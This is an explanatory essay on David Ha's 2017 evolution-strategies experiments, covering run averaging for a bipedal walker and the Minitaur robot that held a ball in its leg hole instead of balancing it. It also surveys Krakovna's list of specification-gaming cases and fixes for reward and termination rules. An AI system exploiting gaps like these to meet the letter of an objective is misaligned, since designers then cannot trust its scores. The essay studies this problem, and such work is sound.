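# David Ha's "Evolving Stable Strategies" (2017) and agents that exploit their simulators

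## What the post set out to do, and how evolution strategies work

"Evolving Stable Strategies", a blog post published on 12 November 2017, describes how the machine-learning researcher David Ha trained simulated robots with evolution strategies. An evolution strategy (ES) is a search method that tries many randomly varied sets of parameters, scores each one, and shifts the next batch towards those that scored well. In one trial, a four-legged robot that was supposed to carry a ball on its back let the ball slide into a gap in its body and walked on with it there. This trial later appeared in a list of AI systems that met their objectives in unintended ways, maintained by Victoria Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind.

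Ha came to research from finance. He had been head of interest rates trading at Goldman Sachs in Japan, according to Sakana AI, which he later co-founded and now runs. In 2017 he worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and an April post on Google's research blog, *Teaching Machines to Draw* (2017), lists him as a "Google Brain Resident". "Evolving Stable Strategies" appeared on his own blog two weeks after "A Visual Guide to Evolution Strategies" (29 October 2017), which explained the algorithms on two-dimensional test functions. In the new post he applied them to robots. "Stable" in the title refers to his aim of finding controllers that work reliably across many runs, since a walking robot may cross one stretch of random terrain only because that stretch was easy. He found such a controller for a difficult walking task by averaging each candidate's score over 16 runs.

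### The search loop

The controller is called a policy, which is a function that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Ha's policy was a small neural network with two hidden layers and one output per motor. Once the network's layout is fixed, its weights determine the policy, so a policy can be described by a long list of numbers, usually written θ.

The policy acts in an environment, which consists of the simulated world and the rules for scoring and ending a run. At each time step, the policy receives an observation and returns an action. The environment then returns the next observation and a reward, a number that the programmer chose as a measure of how well the run is going. A complete run is called a rollout. The policy's fitness is the total reward from one rollout, or the average total over several.

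The search is a short loop built around two functions, "ask" and "tell". Ha borrowed this interface from a library by Nikolaus Hansen, the author of one of the algorithms below. The program calls "ask" to get a population, which is a batch of candidate parameter lists that the ES draws at random from a probability distribution. The program loads each candidate into the network, runs a rollout and records the total reward. It then calls "tell" to pass the totals to the ES, which moves its distribution towards the better candidates. The loop repeats until the best candidate clears a threshold that the user has set.

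OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), a blog post that accompanied a paper of the same name, describes the procedure as "guess and check" on parameters. The method treats a rollout as a function that takes a million numbers, the policy's parameters, and returns one number, the total reward. It assumes nothing about what happens in between. Only the total reward enters the update, so two policies with the same total count as equally good, however differently the robots moved.

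Ha contrasted this with reinforcement learning (RL), the more common way to train such policies. He wrote that RL algorithms require a reward at every time step. In OpenAI's account of the standard method, the program records every state, action and reward, then uses backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to a network's output, to make the actions that preceded good rewards more likely. This extracts more information from each run, but it is harder when a reward arrives long after the action that earned it. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind OpenAI's post, showed that the variance of a simple RL gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of time steps, while the variance of the ES estimate does not depend on it. However, on most of the Atari games tested, ES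 needed three to ten times as much data as A3C, an RL method of the time, to reach the same final performance.

Ha's contrast is a little too sharp, though, because RL can also work from one reward per run. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe how Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard RL method for language models, scores each complete response once and applies the resulting signal to every word fragment in it. The two approaches still differ in where they add randomness. RL varies the actions and backpropagates, whereas ES varies the parameters and needs only the scores.

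Researchers are still comparing ES with RL, now on models far larger than small robot controllers. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used a simplified version of OpenAI's method, with a population of only 30, to adjust all the parameters of language models with up to eight billion parameters. On an arithmetic puzzle, a three-billion-parameter model reached 60.5% accuracy with ES and 32.5% with the best RL run. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) did not reproduce that lead, finding that ES came within three to four percentage points of the RL method GRPO but did not beat it. Ba and colleagues found that GRPO produced larger gains, on average, on the first attempt at a problem, while ES produced larger gains when the model had 16 or 32 attempts.

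### The gradient estimate, worked by hand

How does a list of scores tell the search which way to move? The version from Salimans and colleagues, which Ha calls OpenAI-ES, estimates a gradient, the direction in parameter space in which fitness rises fastest. Write F(θ) for the fitness of a policy with parameters θ. The method adds random noise σε to the parameters, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution and σ is a fixed number that sets the size of the variations. The estimate is

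(1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε) · ε]

where E means the average over many draws of ε. In words: multiply each random variation by the score it earned, average the products, and divide by σ. The search then takes a small step, of a size the user sets, in the direction of the result.

In a one-parameter example, suppose F(θ) = −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. The search starts at θ = 0 with σ = 1 and evaluates two variations, ε = +1 and ε = −1.

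- At θ = 1 the score is −(1 − 3)² = −4, and −4 times +1 is −4.
- At θ = −1 the score is −(−1 − 3)² = −16, and −16 times −1 is +16.

The average of −4 and +16 is 6, which equals the derivative of F, −2(θ − 3), at θ = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the search moves to θ = 0.6, and the fitness rises from −9 to −5.76.

The first line alone would have sent the search the wrong way, since −4 points towards lower θ. Comparing it with the opposite variation corrects this, which is why Salimans and colleagues always evaluate ε and −ε as a pair. The exact match with calculus is special to quadratic curves like this one. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, a study of an ES variant for language models of up to 14 billion parameters, show that for any quadratic function the scaled difference between a pair's two scores equals the slope in that direction, however large the variation. The size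 of a single pair's estimate still depends on the draw. With ε = ±2 the same sum gives 24, or 6 times ε². Over many draws the estimates average to 6 because ε² averages to 1 under the normal distribution.

Fitness in robotics is rarely so smooth. The total score can jump depending on whether a foot catches an edge or clears it. The noise also helps here, because the method in effect climbs a blurred copy of the fitness function, in which each point takes the average score of its neighbourhood. Suppose a policy scores 1 whenever θ is above 1 and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0 the true slope is zero, so it gives no direction. With σ = 1 the blurred function has a slope of about 0.24 at that point, because some of the variations land beyond the edge and score 1.

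*Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) introduced the family of methods that OpenAI-ES belongs to, which adjust a probability distribution to raise the expected fitness of the samples drawn from it. OpenAI-ES keeps the spread of that distribution fixed, while the other two methods in Ha's post adapt it. Hansen's *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) explains how CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation) moves the centre to a weighted average of the best candidates and adjusts both the overall step size and the shape of the distribution, which can stretch along a promising diagonal. PEPG (parameter-exploring policy gradients) follows a gradient estimated from the whole population, including the poor candidates. Ha's version adapts a separate spread for each parameter but doesn't track how parameters vary together, which saves a lot of computing because the matrix in CMA-ES has a million entries for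 1,000 parameters. Ha preferred CMA-ES below about a thousand parameters and usually turned to PEPG above several thousand.

### Deterministic and stochastic policies

The network described so far is deterministic, so the same observation always produces the same action. That is a handicap for some tasks. In rock-paper-scissors the best policy is random, and in robot control some randomness during training can help the search get past a mediocre policy, such as standing still to avoid falling.

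Ha made his policies stochastic by making their weights random. Each weight has a mean and a spread instead of a fixed value, and the network draws a new weight from that distribution at every time step. The ES searches over the means and spreads. It adds its own noise when it generates a candidate, but the candidate's means and spreads then stay fixed for the whole rollout. Because the random weights make a robot's movements slightly imprecise, a gait that works only when every movement is exact will score badly.

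Randomising every parameter doubles the number of values to search. Ha found that for many tasks that require exploration, he could keep the weights deterministic and randomise only the biases, the constants that each unit of a network adds to its weighted inputs. This adds far fewer values, since a layer that connects 64 inputs to 64 units has 4,096 weights but only 64 biases. He often needed a policy of this kind for the harder walking tasks in Roboschool, a set of simulated robots from OpenAI. He reports this from experience and gives no figures comparing the variants, so it is best read as a practitioner's tip.

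### Simulators and the code around them

All of these robots existed only in software. A physics simulator is a program that computes how bodies move and collide in small time steps. Ha's robot tasks ran mostly in PyBullet, a Python interface to the Bullet physics engine. According to *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), Bullet solves the equations of motion for jointed rigid bodies at each step, subject to constraints such as contact between bodies and the limits of each joint, and then updates their positions and speeds. The robot's dimensions and masses come from a separate description file.

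Tan and colleagues trained the Minitaur, a four-legged robot by Ghost Robotics whose simulated model Ha also used. They give the usual reasons for starting in simulation, which is "faster, cheaper and safer". Each fall can damage a real robot, and somebody has to set it back on its feet. ES strengthens the case for simulation because it needs thousands of complete runs. Ha's simplest example, a toy car that drives towards a ball, took 50 rounds with 32 candidates each, or 1,600 rollouts, which a 2014 laptop finished in five minutes.

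A simulator only approximates reality, and policies that depend on its inaccuracies tend to fail on real machines. In Bullet, for example, motor commands take effect and sensor readings return without delay. Signals take time on the real Minitaur, and Tan and colleagues often saw controllers from a delay-free simulation start to oscillate on it until they added the delay to the model.

The programmer defines what the robot should do in task code, which is written around the physics simulator. In Tan and colleagues' version, the reward at each step is the distance the robot's base has moved in the desired direction, minus a small penalty for energy use. A rollout ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the base tilts by more than 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. Bullet would keep computing the motion of a toppled robot indefinitely. A tilt of 30 degrees counts as a fall only because of the termination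 rule, which is one line of task code. Current tools keep the same division. *Load custom quadruped robot environments*, a tutorial for the widely used toolkit Gymnasium, treats the settings for simulation, termination and reward as separate things to adjust.

A simulated robot can earn an undeserved score because of a physics bug or a design gap. A physics bug is an error in how the simulator computes motion or contact, such as letting bodies pass through each other. A design gap is a difference between the task as coded and the task as intended, and it can exist even when the physics is correct.

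Both can lead to specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. They count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so even a flawless reward formula doesn't prevent specification gaming if the simulator has a flaw the agent can exploit.

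Whether ES is more or less prone to this kind of exploitation than RL is unsettled. Qiu and colleagues report that when they trained language models to give concise answers, RL tended to exploit the reward unless they added a penalty, and ES did not. They attribute the difference to ES improving the average score of a whole neighbourhood of policies, so that a trick that works only at one precise setting of the parameters gains little. That seems right, but only for fragile tricks. A trick that is easier to keep up than the intended behaviour will survive the averaging, and wedging a ball in a robot's body, where it can no longer roll off, looks very much like such a trick.

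## The scored trials: averaging many runs to get reliable walkers

Ha's main experiment used a simulated two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world seen from the side. Oleg Klimov built the task, BipedalWalkerHardcore-v2, on Box2D, the physics engine used in the game Angry Birds. Each run uses a new, random course of stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground, and the walker must reach the far end within a time limit without falling over. Ha found it fairly easy to train a walker that could finish a course, but hard to train one that did so consistently.

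### The task and its pass mark

At every time step the policy receives 24 numbers. Four describe the tilt and motion of the walker's body, ten give the angles and speeds of its joints and whether each leg touches the ground, and ten are lidar readings of the distance to the terrain. The policy returns four torques, one for each hip and knee. None of the inputs gives the walker's position on the map.

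According to Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker* documentation, which describes the task's current version, the walker earns points for moving forward, totaling a little over 300 at the far end. It loses 100 points for falling and a few for using its motors. A run ends when the body touches the ground, when the walker passes the end of the terrain, or after 2,000 time steps. The task counts as solved when a policy averages at least 300 points over 100 consecutive runs.

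A walker can fall only rarely and still reach that pass mark. Suppose, for illustration, that a completed crossing scores 320 and a fall halfway scores 50 (150 for the distance minus 100 for the fall). Seven falls in 100 runs then give an average of 301, and eight give 298. An average of 225 would correspond to about 35 falls, so a policy can complete most of its runs and still be far from solving the task.

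### Why Ha averaged 16 runs

When Ha trained without averaging, his best agent scored only 220 to 230 in the 100-run test. When he used the average of 16 runs as each candidate's fitness, a policy evolved with PEPG passed 300.

Ha attributed this to luck, because some maps are much easier than others. A weak candidate on an easy map can outscore a strong candidate on a hard one, and the search then moves towards the weak one. In an invented example, candidate A would average 250 points over many maps and candidate B would average 290, and the terrain makes single scores vary with a standard deviation of 60. A beats B about 32% of the time if each gets one run, but only about 3% of the time if each score is the average of 16 runs.

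Both figures follow from the normal distribution. The difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of 60 × √2, or about 85 points, so B's 40-point lead is less than half a standard deviation. Averaging 16 runs divides that standard deviation by √16 = 4, to about 21 points, so the same lead is nearly two standard deviations.

Averaging also works against candidates that do very well on some maps and badly on others. For example, suppose one walker always scores 290, while an inconsistent one scores 320 on half of the maps and 100 on the rest. The inconsistent walker averages only 210 but wins half of all single-run comparisons. Over 16 runs, it needs at least 14 good maps to come out ahead, which happens about 0.2% of the time. Averaging matters most for a method such as CMA-ES, which uses only the ranking of the candidates and not the differences between their scores.

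Luck also distorts the final choice of policy, because the top scorer in a large batch tends to be both good and lucky. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a study in which a language model helps to evolve RL algorithms, the winning programs scored lower on seven of nine tasks when retested than they had during selection. Ha's 100-run test guards against this by running the finished policy on new maps.

Averaging cannot filter out a trick that works every time. In the web version of a later study by Ha, *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, the search could also change the walker's body. When the body's dimensions had no limits, the search produced an extremely tall walker that "solved" the task by falling over and landing near the exit.

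### The price of averaging

Each candidate now needs 16 times as many runs. Ha used the 16-run approach as a baseline in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018). He had 192 candidates in each generation, so one update of the search took 3,072 rollouts. The walker with the original body passed a score of 300 in just under 4,600 generations, or about 14 million rollouts, which took 40 hours on a 96-core machine. Its network had only 2,804 parameters, with 24 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and four outputs.

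Averaging also helps less as the search progresses, because the surviving candidates become more alike. If A and B in the example differed by 10 points instead of 40, the 16-run averages would rank them wrongly 32% of the time, as often as single runs did with the 40-point gap. Getting back to 3% would take 256 runs of each candidate.

Wang and Lu (2026) argue against heavy averaging in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*. With a fixed budget of runs, evaluating every candidate k times cuts the number of generations by a factor of k, and an ES needs many generations to adapt its distribution. Their method runs each candidate once, repeats a small number of runs to measure the noise, and weights each candidate by its estimated chance of being among the best. It beat the usual methods when the budget was tight and the rankings were unreliable, including on RL tasks.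 The extra steps were a disadvantage when the rankings were already reliable, so they added a test that switches back to ordinary CMA-ES. *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise* (2024) keeps the averaging but has the algorithm estimate how many repeats are worthwhile as it runs.

Ha, though, wanted a policy that would pass a reliability test, and he was willing to use more computing time to get one rather than keep to a fixed amount. He compared this with engineering, where a design has to meet a safety factor, and noted that with enough computing power he could have averaged over all 100 runs and optimised for the test directly. That is a reasonable defence of averaging, but it doesn't show that 16 was a good number of runs. He reports results only with and without averaging, and four or eight runs might have been enough.

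### The robot arm and the smaller tasks

Ha applied the same averaging to a simulated Kuka robot arm that had to pick up an object. He simplified the task by giving the policy the object's coordinates instead of a camera image. The policy earned 10,000 points for a successful grasp and nothing for a failure, minus a small penalty for energy use.

Averaging also helps the search compare policies that succeed some of the time. A single run shows only whether the arm succeeded, but an average over 16 runs rises by 625 points with each success, so it can separate a policy that succeeds three times from one that succeeds five times. The search still needs some candidate to succeed occasionally. If every attempt fails, candidates differ only in their energy deductions, which favour an arm that barely moves.

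The best policies, both deterministic and stochastic, picked up the object 70 to 75% of the time, and Ha wrote that there was room for improvement. Noise in the scores may be part of the reason they did no better. For an arm with a true success rate of 70%, the rate measured over 16 attempts has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which makes it hard to distinguish from an arm that succeeds 75% of the time. But the policy network or the search may equally have reached its limit, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

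Training time varied widely between two easier tasks. CMA-ES trained the toy racecar in five minutes on a laptop. The car received the ball's relative position as input and only had to steer towards it. A simulated four-legged "ant" took hours on a multi-core machine, using PEPG with a population of 256, and reached a score of 3,000. That score looks typical, because Ha later trained a closely related ant ten times and got an average of 3,139, with individual runs between 2,693 and 3,447.

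Ha ran all of these experiments with estool, a small program he published with the post. It starts many processes, gives each one its own copy of the simulator and its own random numbers, and collects the scores. This suits ES because the processes need to exchange only parameters and scores. The number of runs per candidate is a command-line setting, and for most tasks Ha recommended 16 on a 64-core machine. The entry *Evolution Strategies Tool* in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to the code to December 2022. The code depends on a 2017 version of OpenAI's Gym toolkit and breaks with later ones, so anyone repeating the trials today has to install old software.

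### How much the walker results can support

Ha did not say in the post how many times he trained each version from scratch. Training begins with random numbers, so a second attempt with the same settings can produce a noticeably better or worse policy.

A year later, Ha trained the original walker ten times with 16-run averaging and tested each policy over 100 runs. The average scores were 313, 306, 300, 283, 311, 295, 307, 309, 292 and 279, with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 11.9. Six of the ten policies reached the pass mark, so the method is less reliable than a single success suggests. The score of 313 that Ha used as his main baseline, and described as coming from a representative run, was the best of the ten.

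Scores in the 313 run varied from map to map with a standard deviation of 53, so the average from a 100-run test is uncertain by about 5 points. A policy that averages 302 could easily fail a second test. The 5-point uncertainty is still well below the 11.9-point spread between training runs, so most of that spread probably reflects real differences between the policies.

The gap between training with and without averaging was at least 70 points, about six times the spread between the ten runs. Luck in training is a poor explanation for a gap that large, unless training without averaging is far more erratic. The training budget is a bigger problem for the comparison, because Ha does not give the total number of runs behind the 220 to 230 score. If the agent trained on single runs had the same number of generations, it got one-sixteenth of the experience, and a fair test would have given it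 16 times as many generations or a population 16 times as large. I expect averaging would keep some advantage on a task this noisy, but we can't tell from the post how much.

The comparison with RL is weaker. Ha also trained the walker with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard RL method that limits how far each update can change the policy, and it scored 240 to 250. He wrote that he had tuned PPO "to the best of my ability", but he also tuned the ES side and had written the ES code himself. The result shows what one skilled user achieved with PPO in 2017. Ha seems to have read it similarly, since he predicted that somebody would solve the task with PPO or another RL algorithm and asked readers to tell him if they did.

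He also wrote that, as of October 2017, his was to his knowledge the first solution to the task.

### The task since 2017

In January 2018, about two months after the post, Ha added a note that a programmer with the username dgriff777 had solved the task with RL. The programmer reached an average score of 300 using A3C and an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one time step to the next. Ha reports that training took 48 hours on a 72-CPU machine. That is about 3,500 CPU-hours, compared with about 3,800 for his own solution, so neither method clearly needed less computation at that point. The ES policy was simpler, however, because it had no memory.

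RL then became much faster. The programmer's notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *RL A3C Pytorch Continuous*, now give a training time of 20 to 40 minutes with 18 parallel processes and no graphics processor. OpenAI Gym's *Leaderboard*, a community-edited page, lists a solution that averaged 312.10 after only 3,593 training runs, compared with 14 million in Ha's 2018 baseline. Another entry averaged 319 over 10,000 test runs, a much stricter test than 100 runs. Some of these results are for version 3 of the task, in which the lidar reports the closest obstacle instead of the furthest, so they are not strictly comparable with Ha's. But the difference is so large that RL can almost certainly solve the task with far less data.

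ES remained practical for people with many processors. In *How to run evolution strategies on Google Kubernetes Engine*, Tang and Ha (2019) solved the walker again, and training ran five times faster on a cluster than on a single 64-core machine. They used CMA-ES, so the original success did not depend on PEPG, though Ha took part in both experiments.

By 2025 and 2026, researchers were mostly using the walker to test how well a policy handles terrain it has never trained on. *TRACED* (2025), which describes a method for generating training terrain, uses the Hardcore version as one of six unseen tests. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a single terrain as solved at 230 points, so "solved" no longer always means an average of 300.

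These newer studies usually report several training runs, and the results can vary widely. *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (2026) compares ways of choosing the order in which a walker meets different terrains, with five training runs for each. A hand-designed order averaged 117 points on the study's own test, but individual runs ranged from 37 to 165.

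## The robot that cheated at carrying a ball

Ha tried to make his policies stable both by averaging and by training robots on harder tasks than they would face afterwards. He compared the second method to monks who practise lifting weights while standing on a pole, and cited research in which simulated sumo wrestlers could also walk against a wind without further training. He tried it on the Minitaur by making the robot carry objects on its back, which led to the only exploit the post documents.

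### From a duck to a ball

The carrying task came from Erwin Coumans, a developer of the Bullet simulator. He had put a duck on the simulated Minitaur's back and ended the run if the duck fell off. He hoped that a gait steady enough to keep the duck in place would also work on the real robot.

Ha first used CMA-ES to train a Minitaur to walk with nothing on its back. When he added the duck without any more training, the robot sometimes carried it across the room and sometimes lost it. He then trained a policy with the duck in place and concluded that the duck had not made the task much harder, because its flat bottom kept it from sliding off.

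Ha made the task much harder by replacing the duck with a ball, which can roll in any direction. CMA-ES found a policy in which the robot let the ball slide into a hole in its body meant for the legs, then walked on with the ball inside instead of balancing it. Ha wrote that this policy "still technically carried the ball across the floor" and captioned the animation "Learning to cheat".

He then made the ball smaller. This time CMA-ES found a stochastic policy that could walk while balancing the ball, and the same policy could also carry the duck.

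Ha concluded that a search algorithm driven by an objective will exploit "any design flaws in the environment" to reach it. "Any" is too strong, because a search can exploit only the flaws that its random variations happen to reach, and a single case can't show that they reach every flaw. But CMA-ES did find this one, guided only by total scores.

Whether the robot cheated depends on the purpose of the task. Ha used the ball to make the robot practise a steadier gait. A ball stuck in a hole doesn't require a steady gait, so the policy completed the task without getting the training the task was supposed to provide. If the aim had been to get a ball across a room, a secure pocket would have been a better solution than balancing it.

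### Why the cheat paid

Coumans published the code for his duck task on 29 October 2017, two weeks before Ha's post. Despite its title, Coumans's *minitaur gym environment with bunny on its back* (2017) loads a duck. At each time step, the robot's reward is the distance its body has moved forward, in metres, minus 0.005 times the energy its motors have used. The code also has penalties for drifting sideways and for shaking up and down, but both have a weight of zero, so the robot loses no points for jolting its cargo.

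Three events can end a run early:

- The duck touches the ground.
- The body tilts too far. The code takes the dot product of the body's "up" direction and the true vertical, which is 1 for a level robot, and ends the run below 0.85. That corresponds to a tilt of about 32 degrees.
- The body's height falls below 0.13 m.

None of these rules requires the duck to be on the robot's back. While the robot walks, the code checks only whether the duck is touching the ground, not where the duck is.

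Under these rules, a robot earns the same reward per metre whether the ball is on its back or in its leg hole, but the ball's position affects how long the robot can keep walking. The policy makes a decision every 0.01 seconds, so a full run of 1,000 steps lasts ten seconds. The following scores are invented. They are based on a walking speed of 0.4 m per second and exclude the energy penalty.

| Behaviour | How the run ends | Score |
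|---|---|---|
| Stands still with the ball on its back | Time runs out | 0 |
| Walks with the ball on its back and drops it after two seconds | The ball touches the ground | 0.8 |
| Lets the ball slide into the hole and keeps walking | Time runs out | 4 |

The third robot scores five times as much as the second, although it walks no better. An ES that receives only these totals will move towards the third.

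The intended solution was also hard to find, because the policy in Coumans's task cannot sense the duck. It receives 28 numbers: the angle, speed and torque of each of the eight motors, and four numbers for the orientation of the body. To balance a ball with these inputs, a robot would have to detect the ball's movement from small changes in tilt and motor load. This was even harder for Ha's network, which had no memory to follow those changes over time. Holding the ball in a leg hole avoided the problem, because the robot no longer had to track it.

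All of this assumes that Ha's ball task kept Coumans's rules. Ha wrote that he had taken one of Coumans's examples and that building the ball version took little effort, which suggests that he changed little. But *env.py*, the part of Ha's estool program that loads each task, takes the ball task from a separate file of Ha's own, where he could have edited the rules. He seems to have done so for at least one other robot, since the same program has an option for a "no death" version of the simulated ant.

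The robot walked across the floor with the ball in the hole, so whatever Ha's exact code was, it did not end the run when the ball left the robot's back.

### A design gap, not a physics bug

Ha's account is consistent with the simulator's physics being correct. The ball rolled into an opening and the sides of the opening held it up, as could happen with a real ball and a real robot of the same shape. The test for contact with the ground was also correct, since the ball was not touching the ground.

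We can tell a design gap from a physics bug by imagining a perfect simulator in place of Bullet, with the robot's shape, the reward and the termination rule unchanged. A trick that relied on the ball passing through solid parts would stop working. The leg-hole trick would still earn reward, because the code would still count a ball in the hole as being carried.

Small errors in the simulator's physics may still have helped. Slightly too much friction, for example, could have kept the ball from bouncing out. A short animation isn't enough to rule this out, but running the same policy in a second simulator would be a good test. The hole in the simulated robot might also be larger than the one in the real Minitaur. If so, the mistake would be in the robot's description file, and Bullet would still have computed the motion correctly for that body.

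The two problems need different remedies. Coumans's code varies the robot's physical properties at the start of each run so that a policy cannot depend on one exact set of simulated values. This helps guard against inaccurate physics, but it does not fix the leg hole if every variant of the robot has one.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) examine how a programmer turns an intention into an environment, which is the step where design gaps arise. The programmer has to decide where each run starts, what the policy can sense, how strong the motors are and when a run ends. They did not study cheating, but when they used RL on robots simulated in Bullet, they found that such choices, which can look like technical details, can strongly affect what a policy learns.

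### Why averaging does not help

Averaging over 16 runs does not filter out a trick as reliable as this one, and can even favour it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the search has found a fairly good honest policy. It carries the ball 4.5 m in 60% of its runs and drops it after 0.8 m in the rest, for an average of about 3.0 m. A cheating policy carries the ball 4 m every time. If each policy gets one run, the honest one scores higher 60% of the time. If each score is the average of 16 runs, the honest policy needs at least 14 successes to score higher, which happens about 2% of the time.

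Estool can also score a candidate by its worst run instead of its average. That would be worse here, even though it sounds like a stricter safety test, because the honest policy would win only if all 16 of its runs succeeded, which happens about 0.03% of the time.

Ha does not say how many runs he averaged per candidate for the Minitaur. His instructions for estool, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, include a command that loads a trained duck policy from a file whose name suggests he used CMA-ES with a population of 256. If he used the same population for the ball, with his usual 16 runs per candidate, each generation would have taken 4,096 runs, all scored under a rule that let the robot use the hole.

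Varying the starting position might make the trick less reliable. In Coumans's code, the duck always starts at the same point, 0.25 m above the ground, facing the same way. If Ha's ball also had a fixed starting point, a single opening movement could have tipped it into the hole every time.

Reda and colleagues showed that a policy can depend heavily on familiar starts. They trained a two-legged robot from nearly identical poses and then tested it from a very wide range of poses, where it scored about 10 points. A policy trained on the wide range scored 585 in the same test. But scores were lower with varied starts than with similar ones, since a policy trained and tested on the narrow range scored 2,459. Varied starts would also not stop the cheat if the robot learned to guide the ball into the hole from anywhere on its back.

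### Repairing the task

The most direct fix is to end the run when the ball drops below a minimum height. The cheating robot would then stop earning reward as soon as the ball entered the hole.

Measuring that height from the floor would be a mistake, because the robot can raise and lower its body. Suppose the ball's centre is 0.30 m above the floor when it rests on the robot's back and 0.23 m when it is in the hole, and the programmer sets the limit at 0.26 m. A cheating robot with the ball in the hole can straighten its legs by 5 cm, which lifts the ball to 0.28 m, and pass. An honest robot with the ball on its back fails if it crouches by 5 cm, because the ball drops to 0.25 m. Measuring from the robot's body, along the body's own "up" direction, avoids both errors.

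Even the better limit captures only part of what Ha wanted. For example, a robot could still trap the ball against its back with a raised leg, and the programmer would need another rule to prevent that. Covering the hole would be simpler, but it would make the simulated robot less like the real Minitaur.

Another option is to record unsafe behaviour in a separate score. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated navigation tasks, gives a robot a reward for completing its task and a cost for running into clutter. OpenAI found that agents trained without a limit on the cost often behaved unsafely while maximising the reward.

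A programmer with the username riveSunder applied the same idea to carrying tasks in *Open Safety Gym*, also called OpenSafety. In three of its 11 tasks, a Minitaur carries a duck, a cube or a sphere. The robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost when the cargo falls below a threshold height. riveSunder credits Ha's post as the inspiration for one set of three tasks.

A separate score can expose a problem only if the programmer measures the right thing. The threshold matters here because the robot that cheated by using the leg hole would incur no cost if only contact with the ground counted.

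The programmer also has to decide how to combine the penalty with the reward. In the invented example above, the cheating robot scored 4 and the honest one 0.8. Subtracting 0.1 points for each second that the ball spends in the hole would reduce the cheating robot's score to about 3, which is still much higher than 0.8. The penalty would have to exceed 0.32 points per second for the honest robot to score higher, and a programmer who doesn't know about the cheat can't calculate that figure in advance.

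Ranking policies first by how often they drop the ball avoids this calculation, but it would place a robot that stands still with the ball on its back above one that walks well and occasionally drops it. The rule therefore needs to allow occasional drops or require some forward movement.

riveSunder compared three approaches with a simple ES on a two-wheeled robot that had to drive forward without falling over. When the ranking ignored the cost, the best policy drove ahead with no regard for whether the robot stayed upright. The ES learned effective policies both when it considered the cost first and when it merged the cost into the reward, with the cost making up about a sixth of the total. So the separate score had no clear advantage over a well-chosen penalty in this small test. The robot carried nothing, and the comparison leaves open how either approach would handle a Minitaur with a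 ball.

### What the smaller ball changed

Ha made the ball smaller to stop the cheating. He also reports a stochastic policy for the smaller ball but does not mention one for the larger. If the cheating policy was deterministic, he changed two things at once. He gives no scores for either ball and does not say how many times he trained each version, so the cause of the improvement is unknown.

The size of the ball seems the more likely cause. A small enough ball would fall through the hole and touch the ground, ending the run, so the robot could no longer keep the ball there. The imprecision of a stochastic policy should interfere more with balancing the ball than with holding it in the hole. But the randomness may have helped the search get past the cheat, or the second attempt may have been luckier. Training each kind of policy several times with each size of ball would separate these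 explanations.

Ha reports that the new policy could also carry the duck. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because his first walking policy could already carry the duck some of the time, even though it had never trained with anything on the robot's back. To find out whether practice with the ball made the robot steadier, he would have had to compare how often each policy kept the duck on.

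## The list of cheating agents and what other cases add

Ha's ball-carrying robot became known among AI safety researchers through lists of similar cases. The writer Gwern Branwen keeps one in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay about a story in which a military neural network appears to find tanks in photographs but has only learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Branwen gathered decades of retellings, found that their details conflicted, and concluded that the story was probably an urban legend. He argued that people should use real examples instead, and he includes Ha's robot among them.

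Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018) merged the lists of Branwen, the AI researcher Catherine Olsson and others into one spreadsheet. Krakovna posted it on 2 April 2018 with 30 entries and a form for submitting more. By April 2020, when she and colleagues described it on DeepMind's website, it had around 60. A revised copy has 69, seven of them about language models. It is titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, the name of a related problem, but its entries come from the same list.

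*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet from 2024, credits the case to "Otoro, 2017", after the web address of Ha's blog, so searching the list for Ha's name won't find it. The description closely follows Branwen's, in which the robot drops the ball into "a leg joint" and wiggles across the floor, but Ha wrote of a hole meant for the legs. Changing the hole to a moving joint makes the behavior sound like a physics bug in which solid parts overlap.

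The revised copy has "a hole in its leg joint", which is closer. It also gives an intended goal and a misspecified goal for each case. For the Minitaur, the intended goal is to walk while balancing the ball on the robot's back. The misspecified goal is to walk without dropping the ball on the ground, which matches the rule in Coumans's duck task.

### What the list can and cannot show

The list shows that these failures happen and take many forms. The oldest entries include a program for landing aircraft that produced forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded them as zero. In another, a program that was supposed to repair a sorting routine made it return an empty list, which counts as sorted. Most entries link to an original source, so readers can correct a slip such as "leg joint".

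Krakovna has found the list useful in arguments. People who hear of one case tend to reply that the programmer could simply close the loophole, and she thinks 50 cases make that reply less convincing. She is right that loopholes look more obvious in hindsight. But the 50 loopholes come from 50 projects, and each project could have had only one, which its programmer then closed.

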